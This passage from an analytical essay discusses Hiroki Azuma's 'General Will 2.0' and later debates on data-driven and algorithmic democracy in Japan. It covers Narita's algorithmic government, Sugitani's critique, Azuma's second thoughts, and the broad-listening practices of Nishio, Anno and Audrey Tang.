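The objection is only partly fair as a reading of Rousseau, because Azuma takes the cancelling of pluses and minuses from Rousseau himself. But Rousseau also held that the general will must apply to all citizens alike and is no longer right when it is directed at a particular person or group. A majority's wish to close a minority's class would probably fail that test, which Azuma leaves out of his arithmetic, so the wish would be added to the total like any other.

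Counting strength of feeling could change the result. If each of the ten cares ten times as much as each of the ninety, the sum becomes 90 − 100 = −10, and the class survives. This could protect small groups with much at stake. But a minority that has learned to keep quiet may leave little trace in the data, while a hostile majority can post as angrily as it likes.

In Japan this is a practical concern. Azuma told The Japan Times that the data would show that "many Japanese hate Koreans" and that many want to revise history. He denied that making such feelings visible would by itself solve political problems. He thought intellectuals had long ignored this ugliness, and that Japan had to face it before it could become a better society. He even saw some good in the far right's visibility online, because it forced people to recognize what had been there all along.

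He has a point, since a government that underestimates hatred of a minority will protect that minority badly. But measuring hatred to deal with it is different from letting it constrain policy, and the book proposes both. The Japan Times quotes the book's question, "Why not limit runaway deliberations with the anonymous public's murmurs/tweets?" A hostile majority might see a debate about outlawing discrimination against Koreans as a runaway deliberation, and their tweets would then limit the debate.

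Azuma's ministers could overrule the tweets, and in this case they should. But the power to refuse a policy works against minorities who need change. Hostility can block a law that would protect them, while existing discrimination continues without needing approval. A small group also cannot count on the database to stop a new law aimed at it, because its objections barely affect the total. Such a group would need rights that neither the ministers nor the data can set aside, and courts to enforce them.

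Analysts could at least report results for each group separately, so that the +80 no longer hides the ten. But they would have to know who belongs to which group, and a government database that records a minority's members is itself dangerous where many people hate that minority.

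## The book in later debates on digital and algorithmic democracy

### Narita and government without politicians

Azuma's ministers may not reliably protect minorities, but they, not the database, make the final decision. In 2022 the economist Yusuke Narita proposed doing without ministers. The subtitle of his bestselling book on democracy in the 22nd century predicts that elections will become algorithms and politicians will become cats.

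Kazuya Sugitani (2023), a policy scholar at Iwate Prefectural University, summarizes Yusuke Narita's argument in a review, *成田悠輔 著 『22世紀の民主主義』*. Narita begins with data suggesting that democracies handled Covid-19 and their economies badly, which he blames on the internet and social media rather than on stupid voters. He considers media regulation, electronic voting and election rules that would narrow the gap between generations, but finds that none goes deep enough. He also considers moving to a tax haven, which he sees as only running away from the problem.

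He proposes unconscious data democracy instead, in which software measures people's preferences from many kinds of data and an algorithm picks the policies that, on the evidence, would best satisfy them. Nobody needs to vote or deliberate. Politicians no longer decide anything, so a mascot could replace them.

If the data showed that parents in a city were angry about waiting for nursery places, Azuma's ministers would see that anger and argue about what to do, and they could decide that something else mattered more. Narita's system would compare, say, new nurseries with payments to grandparents and adopt whichever had worked better elsewhere.

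Sugitani finds the two schemes extremely similar and thinks that anyone used to reading philosophy would think of *General Will 2.0* first. He adds that Narita himself admits his ideas are not very new. The schemes are alike in the data they use, since both Azuma and Narita want to learn from behaviour that people did not intend as political. But Sugitani also says Azuma has given up on deliberation, which fits the early magazine essays better than the finished book.

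In his 2013 lecture, Azuma had considered something close to Narita's proposal and rejected it. The consultant Soichiro Komatsu had suggested rating politicians like shares. Azuma took the idea further and imagined the residents of Ota, the Tokyo ward where he lived, voting in real time on everything their representative did, including the appointments in the diary. The representative would then be little more than a hired agent. Azuma thought representative democracy would lead to this if politicians only had to reflect people's wishes. He did not want it because he expected those wishes to be raw feelings, and he thought the politician's job was to keep them under control. The cats that would replace politicians in Narita's proposal could not do this.

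Sugitani's own first objection to Narita is that a government that sees preferences change from day to day may become unable to decide anything. If support for a road toll were 53%, 49%, 52% and 48% on four successive days, an algorithm that followed each day's majority would introduce the toll, drop it, bring it back and drop it again. Averaging would steady the result, but the average over all four days is 50.5% and the average over the last three is 49.7%, so whoever chose the number of days would decide whether drivers pay. Sugitani accepts that careful design might avoid the paralysis, but he doubts that it is good to satisfy preferences at once.

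Sugitani also objects to Narita's claim that evidence can settle questions of value. Narita thinks evidence-based policy currently serves whoever holds power, so he wants data to determine a government's goals as well as its methods. Sugitani's counterexample is Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Whether to revise it depends on how people read the international situation, what kind of country they want and how they remember the last war. Polls on revision are often close, and a crisis abroad could swing them.

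Azuma agrees with Sugitani here, and in 2013 he too used the constitution to show that the general will cannot set values. He said that some Japanese are so attached to Article 9 that tampering with it feels like an attack on their own dignity, and that pooling everyone's knowledge fails when people have attachments of that kind. But his own answer, a deliberating elite, is hardly more democratic than Narita's.

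Sugitani's last objection is that Narita's system would worsen nihilism, by which he means a condition in which people no longer share any values and live only to satisfy their desires. If a society satisfies every preference as fast as possible, people never have to ask which ones are worth satisfying. This is his least precise objection, and it also applies to ordinary elections, as he more or less acknowledges when he says that the real problem may be democracy itself.

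### Azuma's second thoughts

Azuma's views also changed gradually. In 2013 he said he was becoming more and more sceptical about reaching agreement online. He thought this worked only while everyone kept to one question on one level, which people rarely do, because they start discussing what a remark implied or why somebody made it. He thought a town of about 100,000 might manage, because its residents also know each other offline, but a nation could not.

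He remained confident about his own scheme. A city could broadcast its council meetings with residents' comments on the screen, and software could estimate each commenter's age and sex. He said that this was already technically possible and that only people's attitudes stood in the way.

Towards the end of the same session, however, Azuma gave the state a much more active role. Iwao Nakatani, the consultancy's head, had compared Chinese censorship with American surveillance. Azuma replied that he saw no workable model except one in which the state watches the unconscious that the internet makes visible, and sometimes steers or suppresses it. The state might have to stop hate speech before the feeling spread. He recognized the danger to human rights and said he did not know whether governments ought to do this. Such intervention would reverse the relationship in his original proposal, in which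 popular feeling limits the government.

Azuma's conference abstract *Not Political, but Database, Animals* (2014 or later) centers on the danger of populism. After restating the book's argument, he predicts that people will demand ever faster and more transparent connections between the data and government, which could produce "the worst form of populist radicalism". To prevent this, he proposes a "semi-transparent interface" between people's unconscious desires and the deliberation of citizens in small communities.

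The abstract also changes what the book's title refers to. Azuma now uses "general will 1.0" for the desires that the database displays and "general will 2.0" for the interface, which he writes "is not the will". This partly answers the objection from Rousseau scholars, since he no longer needs the interface to be a general will. But they could still object to his calling the database's contents general will 1.0, his name for Rousseau's concept.

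The practical meaning of semi-transparency is less clear. Azuma again uses Niconico as his example, but he does not say who would decide how much the screen shows. Showing everything might let the crowd take over a debate, and showing nothing would restore the closed parliament he had criticized, so the setting would have to fall somewhere in between.

By 2019 Azuma doubted that a constantly updated general will could work. In a three-way conversation that Sugitani quotes, he said that a general will formed in real time becomes unstable, because the nation's opinion changes from one day to the next. Sugitani found no firm reason for this in the conversation. A possible reason appears in the 2013 lecture, where Azuma said that a desire belongs to the moment, whereas a reasoned decision develops over time. In 2013 he had relied on slow elections to balance fast online moods, but by 2019 he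 seems to have thought that the speed damaged the general will itself.

In *The Philosophy of Correctability*, published in Japanese in 2023, Azuma returns to Rousseau, criticizes what he calls "artificial intelligence democracy" and objects that big data misses the individual. He uses "correctability" to describe how a community lasts by continually revising its rules and its understanding of itself.

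Data can miss what is particular to an individual. For example, software might predict a nurse's view of night shifts from the records of 10,000 other nurses, and it might usually be right. But its prediction reflects nurses in general. If she disagrees for a reason that isn't in the records, the software can only treat her view as an error, and she has no way to correct the prediction.

*A dialogue with Hiroki Azuma* (Tang and Azuma, 2026) records a March 2026 conversation at ZEN University in Japan between Azuma and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Azuma introduced correctability through a more extreme dissenter, the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who insists that two plus two equals five while everyone around him believes that reason will improve the world. Azuma thinks that human vitality lies in this kind of refusal, and that politics must make room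 for people who reject a correct answer because they find it suffocating.

In 2013 he thought that Amazon's database could absorb any customer's defiance. His position had changed considerably by 2026, when he asked whether democracy could bring in dissent from outside the technological system. He thus came close to conceding that a database doesn't include everyone who matters.

Azuma also said that people already distort how they express themselves so that AI can process it more easily. He was talking about AI in general, but the remark supports an objection to his book, that people will tailor what they write if they know a government is reading it. He agreed with Tang that optimizing everything tends to make people unhappy, because they become slaves to the standards they have set.

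Azuma had become warier of technological promises in general. In a 2025 interview with the magazine *Kotoba*, he accepted that humanity makes progress but called the idea that technology will suddenly transform the world an illusion and a tool for fraud. He also disagreed with the economist Thomas Piketty, who thinks that economic help for poor white Americans could revive the Democratic Party. Azuma agreed with the philosopher Michael Sandel that dignity matters more to these voters, and said that people need a story in which they are great. If he is right, a system like Narita's could make people better off and still lose their support.

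Azuma has conceded a good deal on populism, instability and the people a database cannot reach, but much less on consent. His worry about populism concerns what happens after desires become visible, and somebody would still have to collect everything behind a semi-transparent screen.

### Broad listening

Japanese politicians have begun to use software to find out what citizens think, but they mostly study what people choose to say. In 2013 Azuma described an early advocate of this approach, his friend Kan Suzuki, a Democratic Party of Japan legislator whose slogan was "from tweets to deliberation". Suzuki saw tweets as immature opinions that discussion should develop into mature ones. Azuma thought most people would agree with Suzuki, and that as long as they did, politics would never make use of what the online crowd knows.

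Broad listening is closer to Suzuki's view than to Azuma's. Hirokazu Nishio (2024), who promotes the practice in Japan, explains it in his talk *Designing for Plurality* as the reverse of broadcasting, because a broad listener uses software to take in many voices at once. He credits the idea to *Plurality*, the book on technology and democracy that Tang wrote with the economist Glen Weyl and a community of contributors.

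Takahiro Anno made broad listening part of his manifesto when he ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024. His team collected public posts on X that quoted and answered his own and automatically filtered out offensive ones, leaving 1,191. Talk to the City, an open-source program from the AI Objectives Institute, turned these into a map of opinions.

| Proposal | What it collects | Who or what decides | Do people know they are taking part? |
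|---|---|---|---|
| Azuma, 2011 | Searches, posts, purchases and other traces | Ministers, with the data as a constraint | Mostly not |
| Narita, 2022 | Many kinds of data about citizens | Algorithms | Mostly not |
| Anno's campaign, 2024 | Public replies to a candidate | The candidate | Yes, though perhaps not that software will map their replies |

Anno's method largely avoids the charge of treating private chat as a political statement, since someone who answers a candidate in public presumably wants politicians to notice. But the 1,191 posts came from people interested enough to respond to one candidate on one platform, in a city of about 14 million. The filter also removed the kind of message Azuma most wanted governments to see. It would probably have removed many of the message-board posts about welfare claimants that he discussed in 2013.

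The filter makes sense because a map full of insults would be of little use to a campaign and might put off everyone else. But a politician who reads only the filtered map could easily underestimate how angry people are.

Nishio's case for broad listening resembles Azuma's in one respect. He describes Japan as ruled by "air", the unspoken mood that Azuma also compared to the general will. Nishio says most Japanese do not want to express opinions under their real names, so leaders must listen to anonymous voices. Azuma valued anonymous message boards for much the same reason.

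Nishio also responds to the worry that whoever processes the data decides what it shows. He draws on the KJ method, which Jiro Kawakita developed in the 1960s for sorting large numbers of notes. Kawakita insisted on grouping similar notes into small groups first, then combining those into larger ones. A manager who starts with three big headings and sorts the notes under them will find only what he already believed. Kawakita's advice is good for mapping opinions, but it doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to decide when two statements are similar.

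In May 2025, supporters of *Plurality* met at Keio University in Tokyo to launch the book's Japanese edition. According to a machine-generated summary of the event, *Plurality Tokyo Namerakaigi #2*, Nishio distinguished sharply between making a collective decision and gathering opinions to understand the world better. He had helped the non-profit organization Mielka build a map of public opinion with Polis, a program that groups people by which statements they agree with. He compared such maps to glasses for decision-makers.

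Azuma similarly called the general will one piece of information, but he also thought it could block a policy, which a pair of glasses cannot do. A Polis map also keeps disagreements visible, whereas Azuma's arithmetic would cancel them out. In the village divided over its language class, the map could show two groups and any statement that both accept, such as a proposal to move the class to a cheaper room. At the same meeting, the political theorist Shigenori Uno said that democracy is never about achieving a single popular will, which implies that there is no general will for software to find.

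Tang told Azuma about a case where this kind of openness changed a policy. In 2020 the Taiwanese government published the code and data behind its mask distribution system. It believed the distribution was fair because everyone lived equally far from a supply. Opposition politicians used the data to show that ten kilometres could mean ten minutes by train in a city and a three-hour wait for a bus in the countryside. They designed a different method and raised it in parliament, and the government adopted it within three days.

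The original system had measured distance correctly, and more measurement would not have shown that distance was the wrong thing to measure. Someone had to argue the point, and that person needed access to the code and a way to make ministers answer. Tang wants every such process to be "inspectable, contestable, and revisable", and said Azuma might call this correctability. Azuma's 2011 scheme let ministers dispute the database's results but gave the public no comparable way to challenge how the database worked.

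In the dialogue Azuma said he was "absolutely in favor of Plurality", but he thinks its tools mostly empower people who are willing to believe that two plus two equals four. He asked how far they could reach those who don't even want to enter the framework. He had made a related point in 2013, when a consultant asked about showing people search results they would dislike. He said the real opposite of a party's supporter is someone who takes no interest in politics and searches for neither party, rather than a supporter of the other party.

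Inviting people to take part can narrow this gap. Mielka reported at the 2025 meeting that more than a million people, mostly in their teens to early forties, had used its election guide, which includes quizzes and policy comparisons. Some of them may have had little interest in politics beforehand, but they all chose to open the guide. Azuma had wanted to hear from people who would never do so.

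The organizers also complained at the same meeting that X charges high prices for access to its data. They introduced Digital Democracy 2030, an open-source project. One of its aims is to let 120 million people deliberate by talking with an AI. That would allow discussion on a scale Azuma had thought impossible, though people would be talking to a machine rather than to each other.

Anno has since entered national politics as the leader of Team Mirai, a party that campaigned on putting Plurality into practice and attracted much attention in the general election of early 2026. Azuma said that people had expected Anno to become "Japan's Audrey Tang", but that electoral success had made the original project harder. Tang was appointed to Taiwan's cabinet and never had to compete for votes. Azuma cited the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that politics rests on distinguishing friends from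 enemies. He said elections work this way, whereas Plurality tries to avoid dividing the world into two sides. He thought Team Mirai might become an ordinary party in which Plurality gradually becomes less important.

Tang replied that a party can hold to both, just as physicists describe light as both particles and waves. Azuma liked the comparison but said that people tend to look at only one side. His doubt seems reasonable, because a party leader who finds a good idea on an opponent's map has a reason not to give the opponent credit.

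Among practitioners, Nishio has taken an interest in Azuma's work. He posted a summary of the 2013 lecture in *The World and Japan 100 years from now*, remarking that it was more interesting than he had expected. In another set of notes, *General Will 2.0 and Audrey Tan*, he asked a chatbot to compare the book with Tang's ideas. The chatbot was right to contrast Azuma's unconscious data with Tang's conscious participation, but it also described Azuma as doing without deliberation, as Sugitani had. These notes are poor evidence that the book influenced broad listening. Nishio traces the idea to *Plurality*, and the software for Anno's map came from the AI Objectives Institute.

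### Readers outside Japan

Outside Japan, the book has reached some recent readers through Byung-Chul Han's attack on dataism, from which they learn nothing of Azuma's later doubts.

English-language interest in Azuma has also moved to his other work. Jacobs's *Tourists of the world, unite!*, published in the British journal *Radical Philosophy* in 2024, reviewed *Philosophy of the Tourist* two years after the translation came out.

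Azuma's later book, *Philosophy of Correctability*, may eventually correct this picture. Urbanomic, which published *Philosophy of the Tourist* in English, announced John D. Person's translation for October 2026, while the German bookseller Schweitzer Online expected it around 10 November. The bookseller's description calls it a sequel about the family, the tourist and the line between open and closed communities, so readers looking for Azuma's second thoughts about Rousseau and data may not realize that the book contains them.
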